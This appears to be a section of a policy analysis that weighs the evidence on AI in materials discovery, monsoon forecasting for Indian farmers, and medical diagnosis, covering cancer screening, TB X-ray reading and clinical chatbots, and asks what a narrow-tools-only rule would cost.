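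Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started from about 48,000 known stable crystals and reported a headline figure of 2.2 million new structures that were stable when compared with known materials. When the researchers also compared the new structures with one another, about 380,000, or roughly one in six, were still stable. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) gave this lower figure in DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*.

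Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals to have a property the user specifies, such as hardness or magnetism. It is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and repeatedly adjusts the elements, their positions, and the size and shape of the repeating unit until they form a plausible crystal. According to Microsoft's *MatterGen* page, the model learned from about 608,000 stable materials, most of which other researchers had calculated rather than made.

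### Few of the crystals are both new and useful

Laboratories had made 736 of GNoME's crystals by the time DeepMind published its results, according to the research index LabIndex. That is about one in 500 of the stable ones. The chemists who made them were working independently, so the matches are good evidence that GNoME can identify stable crystals. They don't show that GNoME led anyone to make one.

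Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then went through the database. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They also objected to the word "materials", which they would reserve for compounds with some use. The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading* quotes one of their main complaints, that many entries assume a neat ordering of metal ions that is unlikely in the real world.

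This complaint exposes a weakness in DFT searches, which usually treat a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, where an ordered arrangement of atoms often has the lowest energy. In a hot furnace, two metals with similar ions tend to swap places at random. A chemist who tries to make the ordered "new" crystal may therefore get a disordered one that others described decades ago.

DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that outside scientists had made. This is a reasonable defence of the paper's credibility, but it doesn't address whether the crystals are useful. Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the methods were promising, and wanted people who know how to make and analyse crystals to be more involved.

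The same problem arose with a single compound suggested by MatterGen. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) asked the model for a crystal with a bulk modulus, or resistance to squeezing, of 200 gigapascals. They made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169. An error of about 15% is a good result for a design made to order. But a later critique, *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound wasn't new. The tantalum and chromium in the sample had mixed at random, and a disordered compound of the same elements, reported in 1972, matches the X-ray measurements well. The critique adds that the 1972 compound was in MatterGen's training data.

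A manufacturer that needs a hard material wouldn't care whether it was new. But if the model returns a material already in its training data, the manufacturer could have searched the database instead.

The robotic A-Lab in California tries to make crystals that have been predicted by computer, but researchers disagree about whether the materials it made in a test were new. Berkeley Lab, which runs it, conducted the test using calculations from GNoME and from the Materials Project, a public database. Robots mixed and heated powders, software identified the product from its X-ray pattern, and an algorithm changed the recipe if the attempt had failed. The developers first reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described them as new. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined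 the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought the software had misread many of the patterns, and that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in disordered form. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the data better, but said the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do by itself.

A-Lab showed that robots can make inorganic powders around the clock. The dispute was over whether any person or machine had correctly identified those powders, and more predictions or faster robots won't help with identification.

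In 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that an AI tool had greatly increased discoveries at a company's materials laboratory. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The paper's figures are therefore not evidence for or against such an increase.

General systems could in principle help make and test materials by choosing experiments and working out why they failed, but the public evidence for this is still slight. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and it planned and carried out two well-known types of reaction. Since then, companies such as Periodic Labs have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build laboratories in which AI directs the search for materials. This funding is weak evidence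 of results, and no product on sale seems to contain a crystal first proposed by GNoME, MatterGen or a laboratory of this kind.

A rule allowing only narrow tools would still permit GNoME, MatterGen and A-Lab's robots, so it would preserve what AI has done for materials science, which is modest so far. It might delay the work that comes after a prediction, but nobody has measured how much general systems speed up that work.

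### How a model learns the weather

In conventional weather forecasting, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses physics equations for the movement of air, heat and water to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Good forecasts of this kind need a supercomputer, which many poor countries don't have.

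An AI weather model learns the step from past weather instead. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, give the general form:

$$x(t+\Delta t)=\mathcal{N}\big(x(t),\,b(t),\,\theta\big)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state of the whole atmosphere at time $t$, including its winds, temperatures and humidity, $b(t)$ is outside conditions such as sea temperature, and $\theta$ is the numbers inside the neural network $\mathcal{N}$ that training adjusts. The step $\Delta t$ is usually six hours. Training scores each prediction by how close it is to the atmosphere's actual next state. To make a forecast, the model starts with today's atmosphere and then uses each output as its next input. With six-hour steps, a week takes 28 steps and a 35-day forecast takes 140, so small errors can grow along the way.

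These models still depend on physics-based models. Most were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. Each live forecast also starts from a weather agency's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.

Once trained, AI weather models need very little computing power, and some run on a desktop computer. ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, went into regular service in 2025. It uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional forecast and is up to 20% more accurate on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*.

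Tropical rain is a harder test than cyclone tracks, and here the accuracy advantage mostly disappears. Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on one question, the date on which the monsoon rains would start in different parts of India. In the central region where most rain-fed farming takes place, most of the models, AI or not, were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average was, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, most were no better than the average, though the physics-based model and DeepMind's GenCast remained useful for about three weeks. The researchers found that no model was consistently best. (The university's announcement is more enthusiastic, and says that the two AI models eventually chosen "consistently outperformed" conventional ones. The research paper doesn't support that.)

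The low cost of AI weather models matters more than their accuracy. A weather agency can run an AI model on decades of past seasons to find where it fails, which is too expensive with most physics-based models. It can also combine several AI models without owning a supercomputer. Masiwal and colleagues cite evidence that tomorrow's forecast in some low-income countries is less accurate than next week's forecast in rich ones, so poor countries have the most to gain.

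### India's monsoon forecasts

The monsoon brings most of India's rain between June and September, and farmers without irrigation have to time their planting to it. If they sow after the first showers and a dry spell follows, the seedlings die. Sowing too late shortens the growing season. Until recently, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) forecast only when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. That date has little to do with when the rain arrives elsewhere.

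For the 2025 season, India's agriculture ministry worked with researchers from the University of Chicago and elsewhere to produce local forecasts up to four weeks ahead. To suit farmers' needs, they defined the start of the rains as the first five-day wet spell typical of the local rainy season with no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days. They chose two AI models, partly for practical reasons. These were AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, a hybrid that calculates large-scale air movements from physics and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. GenCast did well in the tests but needed around a hundred times as much computing as the others, and another model sometimes predicted that the monsoon would never arrive.

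Neither model was good enough by itself. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that a forecast has to improve on what the farmer already knows, including the fact that it hasn't rained yet. They built a simple statistical model of that knowledge from 124 years of rain-gauge records. For a given week,

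$$P(\text{rains start this week}\mid\text{not started yet})=\frac{P(\text{rains start this week})}{P(\text{not started yet})}$$

In one area of south-central India, the rains start in the last week of June in about 9% of years. They have usually begun by 26 June. If they haven't, the chance that they will start in the coming week is 42%, which implies that only about one year in five is still dry at that date. Farmers still waiting for the rains then would know that a 9% forecast is wrong.

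Against this tougher baseline, the AI forecasts were not reliably better beyond one week, and NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident. The researchers therefore fitted a formula that combined both AI models' rainfall predictions with the rain-gauge statistics, giving each source more weight at the times when it had been most reliable. One week ahead, the combined forecast's error was about 15% smaller than the baseline's on a standard measure for probability forecasts. The advantage was smaller at longer ranges but lasted up to four weeks ahead.

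The ministry sent the results by text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states, and the state of Odisha reached nearly a million more by voice message. The messages gave probabilities rather than instructions because the forecaster can't tell how much risk each family can take. A family that would go hungry if its crop failed may want to be nearly certain before it plants, while one with a wage from the city can take more risk. Precision Development, a non-profit that advises small farmers, tested the wording with farmers beforehand. The phone system was already in place because a pilot the year before had sent 8.6 million farmers the IMD's forecast of total rainfall for the season, as Precision Development explains in *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*.

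The 2025 monsoon was a good test of the forecasts because it was unusual. It reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and five days later it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. A farmer who planted because of the early start would have faced a drought. Both AI models had predicted the pause from the weather on 20 May. The combined forecast was about as accurate as in a normal year, while the historical averages did badly.

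The forecasts were more impressive than their delivery. Each forecast covered a two-degree square, roughly 200 km across, and gave only the week in which rain was likely. In seven squares, the rains began before any message went out, and in five others, one of the messages arrived one to three days after the rains had started.

In May 2026 the IMD launched its own system. Mukherjee (2026) reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that it combines AI with physics-based models and issues a forecast every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, with an error margin of about four days. It covers 3,196 blocks, the administrative units below a district, in 15 states and one union territory. A block is far smaller than a two-degree square, so the new forecasts appear to be much more local.

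On 15 May the IMD predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, according to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*. An editorial in the Deccan Chronicle complained that the monsoon arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin had passed. By 17 June, rainfall across the country was nearly 40% below normal, according to The Straits Times' *India monsoon starts almost 40% short as El Nino curbs rain* (2026). Saha and colleagues report that small farmers have less and less time to sow and that local advice is too weak to help them.

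The forecast that missed was the IMD's long-running one for Kerala, not one from the new AI system. The block forecasts should be judged against rain gauge readings from each block. The shortage of rain doesn't show whether they were accurate, since the IMD had warned of a dry season.

### What a forecast is worth to a farmer

The best evidence comes from Telangana, in southern India, where the average farm is about one hectare and the monsoon supplies 80% of the year's rain. Burlig, Jina and colleagues, in *The value of forecasts*, randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. One group received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, another insurance, and the third neither. Farmers who had expected a longer season than the forecast implied planted less land and spent less on some supplies. Those who had expected a shorter one planted more land, added new crops and spent 34% more before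 the harvest, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025).

The forecast in that trial came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, about 40 days before the rains. The research network J-PAL credits it to recent advances in weather modelling, without mentioning AI, and puts its accuracy at about 73% over the past 50 years. So the trial shows that farmers act on a good early forecast, however it is made. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* credits an AI forecasting system with saving small farmers in Telangana up to $560. If that figure comes from the Potsdam trial, as seems likely, the AI label is a mistake.

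Experiments elsewhere support this. In Pakistan, farmers who received forecasts were less likely to spray pesticide or irrigate just before heavy rain. In Colombia, farmers who received forecasts and crop prices by text message spent less on labour, though it is hard to tell whether the forecasts or the prices were responsible.

None of these results gives a reliable figure for profit, and Aitken and colleagues argue that a single season's trial never could. If farmers pay for protection because a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, and the flood doesn't come, they will look worse off than neighbours who did nothing, even though they made the right choice. A cautious farmer may also accept a lower average income in return for less risk of ruin. Aitken and colleagues therefore prefer to measure whether farmers changed their decisions. This is sensible as long as the probabilities are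 accurate and farmers understand them, since otherwise a changed decision may be a worse one.

Michael Kremer, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who helped run the 2025 project, estimates that it probably brought farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent. At the time, the team had not yet surveyed farmers on whether they had read the messages or acted on them, so it is best to treat his estimate as a hopeful projection. But because text messages are cheap, even a tenth of the estimated benefit would be an excellent return. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to bring weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million farmers within three years, or 60 cents per farmer.

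### Manufacturers and farmers

A better battery material would benefit its manufacturer first. The company could patent it and charge more, or make the same battery for less. Buyers would gain later, when competitors caught up and prices fell. Each would gain only a little, because the material is a small part of what they pay for. A poor household might eventually get a cheaper solar panel, but not soon enough for anyone to plan around it.

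Forecasts can skip most of those steps because they are information, which a government can send to everyone at once. A farmer needs a phone whose number is on the ministry's list and some way to act on the message, such as seed for a different crop or the money to plant an extra field. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh whom the project's partners interviewed, switched to more profitable crops after he read the forecast, and shared it with his neighbours. Labourers who own no land may lose work, since a farmer who expects a short season plants less and hires fewer people.

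The farmers would keep nearly all of this under a narrow-only rule. AIFS and NeuralGCM only predict the atmosphere, and the text messages were written in advance, although the OpenAI Foundation credits "frontier AI" for the advances in forecasting. Farmers would lose the chatbots that answer their follow-up questions in a local language, which the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes as available on basic smartphones. They would lose even less under a freeze. Masiwal and colleagues expect the next improvements in monsoon forecasts to come from better treatment of sea temperatures, distant snow and the land surface, all of which would be changes to the weather model itself.

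Farmers in other countries depend more on governments than on any AI policy for such forecasts. The combined forecast lost little accuracy when the researchers gave it fewer years of rainfall records, so it could probably work in places such as East Africa where records are short. Someone would still have to adapt it, test it and send the messages. Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the project's leaders, says in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that the methods exist but the money and staff to run them in real time and deliver the results are missing.

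## Diagnosis: reading scans and answering patients

"AI diagnosis" covers two very different jobs. A radiologist looking at a breast X-ray has one question to answer, whether it shows signs of cancer, and software trained on enough X-rays can help. A nurse whose patient complains of dizziness has to ask questions to work out what to look for, because the cause may be a skipped meal or a stroke. Narrow tools are good at reading scans but much worse at the nurse's job, which general systems can at least attempt. The people with most to gain from that attempt are those who have no nurse or doctor to see.

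### Mammograms

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray, and the great majority show no cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites tested whether software could take over part of this work by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, a specialist program first sorted the mammograms by risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images.

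Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. These percentages are of all cancers either caught at screening or diagnosed in the two years after a clear screening. Roughly 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The researchers had already found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

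*Interval cancers*, which appear between one screening and the next, are often more aggressive than those found at screening. Doctors diagnosed 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 12% fewer per woman. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded. The Lancet's press release, which appears in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the trial can't support.

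Radiologists in the AI group also found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the control group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been diagnosed later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, so those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Later rounds of screening should help to show which was more common, because if AI mostly found cancers earlier, the control group should have more cancers in the next round.

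Other trials had similar results. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a trial that replaced one of the two radiologists with AI found at least as many cancers, within the trial's margin of error. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, adding AI raised the cancer detection rate by 13.8%.

The Swedish program is a narrow tool. It was trained on more than 200,000 breast examinations, and it takes in a mammogram and produces a risk level and marks on the image. At least one radiologist still did the final reading, and the radiologists in the trial were fairly experienced. Countries with few radiologists need software that can do more of the work alone, and they have such software for one disease.

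### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. Antibiotics can cure it once it is diagnosed, but many people who have it live far from any radiologist. Computer-aided detection software scores a chest X-ray by how strongly it suggests TB. The health programme chooses a threshold, and people whose X-rays score above it get a laboratory test, usually of the sputum they cough up.

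The threshold determines how many people with TB the software catches (its *sensitivity*) and how many people without TB it correctly clears (its *specificity*). As an invented example, suppose a programme X-rays 1,000 adults, of whom 10 have TB. At a low threshold, the software flags 9 of the 10, along with 297 of the 990 others. The laboratory must run 306 tests to confirm 9 cases, or 34 per case. At a higher threshold, the software flags 8 of the 10 and only 99 of the others. That takes 107 tests, about 13 per case, but the programme misses one more patient. A programme with plenty of laboratory tests would probably choose the low threshold, while one with very few might find more patients overall by choosing the high one and X-raying more people.

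Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that software that reads X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB) "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, to screen whole populations and to sort patients who may have TB. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO based it on evaluations of three products. For each, the evaluators picked a threshold and compared the software's specificity with the accuracy of people reading X-rays in the same studies. The studies were too different to combine, so WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives a range of results instead of an average. No single accuracy figure therefore applies to all the software, and a programme has to check its chosen product and threshold on its own population. By June 2025 many more products were on sale, and WHO approved six,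 as reported in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

WHO lets software replace the reader on weaker evidence than the Swedish trial, whose researchers insist on keeping a radiologist. The difference is understandable, because without the software many people with TB would have nobody to read the X-ray, whereas a Swedish woman would still have two radiologists. A false alarm also does less harm in TB screening, since it leads to a sputum test. A missed case is more serious, because the patient goes home and may infect others.

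The software is useful without a general system, because a health worker can compare its score with a threshold and send the patient for a test. The X-ray machine, the laboratory and the drugs are harder to provide, although portable X-ray machines have helped. According to WHO, the main obstacle to reaching everyone is the shortage of screening tools that are both cheap and accurate.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

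A tool that helps doctors while it is on could still leave them performing worse when it is off. Some of the strongest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths that may become cancer. Software can mark likely polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without this software at Polish clinics, before and after the clinics began using it routinely. Doctors found an adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. This may be because doctors come to rely on the marks. In a letter about the study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the bowel wall when they used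 AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, read the result differently. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may focus more on other tasks, such as exposing every part of the bowel. They think this is safe as long as hospitals schedule regular sessions without the AI and measure performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that only better-designed trials could show whether the effect was real. They also pointed out that earlier trials would have overstated the software's benefit if doctors in the control groups had already lost some skill through using AI.

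A Norwegian trial, whose team included Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, has since tested the idea more directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate afterwards was about the same as the rate before. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, so the software didn't help them or noticeably harm them.

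The Norwegian trial is small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Still, its results make a fall as large as the Polish one look unlikely. The Polish figures give an odds ratio of about 0.73. The estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which just excludes 0.73. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of growth. If doctors do lose skill, a rule allowing only narrow AI would not prevent it, because the tools responsible are narrow.

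### Why a fixed list of answers falls short

In a consultation, neither the input nor the list of possible answers is fixed. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, gives the example of a person who reports little more than feeling dizzy. The person needs an ambulance if one side of their body is also weak, but simple advice may be enough if they skipped lunch and felt better after eating. A good answer to the first message is therefore a question, and the best question depends on what the person has already said.

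It is possible to build a narrow tool for part of this. A developer can draw up a list of diseases and a list of symptoms, and estimate how common each symptom is in each disease. If the symptoms are assumed to be independent once the disease is known, then for a disease $d$ and reported symptoms $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

$$P(d\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)\propto P(d)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(s_i\mid d)$$

The assumption greatly reduces the data the tool needs. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms can combine in more than a million ways, far too many to collect patients for each, but the formula needs only twenty numbers per disease and one for how common the disease is. However, the tool ignores anything outside its lists. A patient who mentions that her headaches stop whenever she leaves the house may have a boiler that is leaking carbon monoxide. A doctor may notice this clue, but the tool will miss it unless the developer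 thought to include it.

Online symptom checkers work within limits like these, whatever their exact method. Users enter their symptoms, usually by answering set questions, and get a list of possible causes and advice on how urgently to seek care. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes the first systematic test, in 2015, which used 45 written cases divided equally between emergencies, problems for a family doctor and problems that people could treat at home. Later studies mostly copied this method. Studies cited in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) put the diagnostic accuracy of traditional symptom checkers at only about 20% to 40%. Accuracy may be even lower in real use, because a researcher typed in the cases in the 2015 test, and a worried patient may leave out something important.

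### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tried both a narrow tool and a general system. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries, so most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship. They treat conditions ranging from ear infections to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

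In 2019 and 2020 Penda added decision trees to its electronic records to remind staff of the national guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, they raised adherence to the guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. The trees contained no AI, so a narrow-only rule would not affect them. But *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that they could not cover the variety of patients who came in. Clinical officers still missed diagnoses and failed to ask important questions.

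Penda then built AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, along with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The officer makes every decision, but GPT-4o checks the notes at several points in the visit and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can choose to read, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

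Staff at Penda and OpenAI tested the tool in early 2025 by giving it to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Based on the published figures, about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. But doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

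Getting officers to use the tool well mattered as much as installing it. In the first month, officers often ignored red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The 13% reduction came after Penda coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The officers also seem to have learned from the tool. Among those who could see the warnings, the share of visits in which GPT-4o's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed about level among those who could not. This is the opposite of the skill loss in the Polish study, at least while the tool was on.

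Fewer errors on paper may not make patients healthier. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and most patients did not answer the follow-up call.

A more independent trial followed a few days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with AI. But the confidence interval runs from 45% lower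 to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

It did confirm that the officers' work improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when an officer had used AI Consult. The reviewers also checked 1,000 of the red warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases. The tool cost four cents per patient, less than it appears to have saved in antibiotics.

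Better decisions might not show up in the main result, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks anyway and Penda's standards were already high. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions. A rare but important catch would hardly affect the average. A clinical officer called Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her recognise a possible heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One story can't show how often this happens, but a trial that follows patients for only 14 days could easily count a child sent home with a heart defect as a success.

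### When patients ask for themselves

About one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In a 2026 survey by the health research organisation KFF, 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. A chatbot can therefore do harm by telling a seriously ill person to stay home, or a healthy person to go to an expensive emergency department.

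Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the illnesses they suspected. Some used one of three chatbots, including GPT-4o, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant illness 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people who didn't use them. The chatbot users were also no better than that group at choosing what to do.

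In more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, the person's opening message left out important details. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant illness only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. They suggested 2.2 illnesses per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and people were not good at picking the right ones. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

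These are discouraging results, but the participants were healthy people playing a part, and the models are old. Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, studied people with real symptoms. From June 2025, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to SymptomAI, an experimental chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked questions before giving a final list of possible causes. Two of these asked standard medical history questions, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse, while the other two let Gemini choose what to ask.

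The versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that didn't. A list of five possible causes counted as accurate if it included the diagnosis the person later reported from a doctor. Whether the questions came from a medical textbook or from Gemini made no clear difference. The researchers also asked doctors to read the transcripts of 517 of the conversations and make their own lists, which were less accurate than SymptomAI's.

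The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it sounds, because the doctors had to work from a conversation they could not steer and could not examine the patient. Every patient in the comparison had also seen a clinician and reported a diagnosis, so it is weak evidence about people who never see one. The comparison between versions is more useful, because it suggests that a chatbot can ask for, and recover, much of the information people leave out. Breda and colleagues did not test whether people then make better decisions.

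### How often chatbots miss an emergency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health product, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases with 16 variations of each, such as adding a relative who played down the symptoms. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It also recommended a doctor's visit in about 65% of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home, which matters to anyone who pays for the visit.

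The emergency figure drew wide attention, but it came from only four of the cases, two of a severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The test also required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. To examine the effect of these restrictions, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran an asthma case on five general models. Three of them chose the right letter no more than a quarter of the time. When the same three could answer in their own words, they recommended emergency care every time.

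This apparent vindication of the chatbots did not hold up when the researchers ran all 60 original cases on six models. Free-text answers did slightly worse overall than multiple-choice ones. On the four emergencies, the models' advice was counted as not urgent enough in 17% of the multiple-choice answers and 50% of the free-text ones. In all the free-text answers counted this way, the model told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no option between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the researchers had to count those answers as the latter.

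The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. It still matters, because a person with ketoacidosis should not wait until the evening for an appointment. A fairer test would let the chatbot ask questions and would then record what the person did.

### Health products with a general model inside

In the same tests, ChatGPT Health, a specialist product, gave an acceptable answer to 80.0% of the 60 cases in their basic form, and the six general models averaged 81.8%. The health product seems to have had no advantage, at least at judging urgency from a written description. A specialist product may still be better at other things, such as protecting privacy or using a person's medical records.

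ChatGPT Health, AI Consult and SymptomAI are all medical products built on general models. Penda chose not to train a specialist model so that it could switch to a better general one at any time. In one version of SymptomAI, only an instruction kept the conversation to medicine.

As with PandaOmics, the program that picked rentosertib's target, a narrow-only rule might allow these products if it were based on their purpose, but not if it were based on the underlying model. A company could try to train a model on medical text alone, but patients also talk about their jobs, their boilers and what they had for dinner, in language unlike that of medical text. A model that could follow all this would be close to a general one. By the definition used here, a chatbot that will discuss any complaint, however the patient words it, is not a narrow tool, though lawmakers could reasonably exempt it.

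### Patients with and without a doctor

Women in screening programmes and adults X-rayed for TB by a health worker would keep almost all of the benefit of AI if only narrow tools were allowed. In both cases the question is fixed in advance and a person acts on the answer. The poor would benefit as well as the rich, since TB mainly affects poor people.

Penda's patients would lose something, but it's hard to say how much. Their clinical officers would go back to using decision trees for common conditions and their own judgement for the rest. Based on the first study, about one more visit in every 18 would include a diagnostic error. We can't tell from the randomised trial whether many patients would be worse off as a result.

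People with no clinician would lose the only adviser they can question about any symptom. They would still have internet searches and symptom checkers, and in Bean and colleagues' experiment people using their usual methods did better than people with chatbots. Judging by that experiment, they would be no worse off without chatbots, and might even be better off. SymptomAI's results suggest that a chatbot that asks good questions would do considerably better, and newer models may too. But no trial has yet shown that people without a doctor end up healthier because they can ask a chatbot, so the size of their loss is mostly guesswork.

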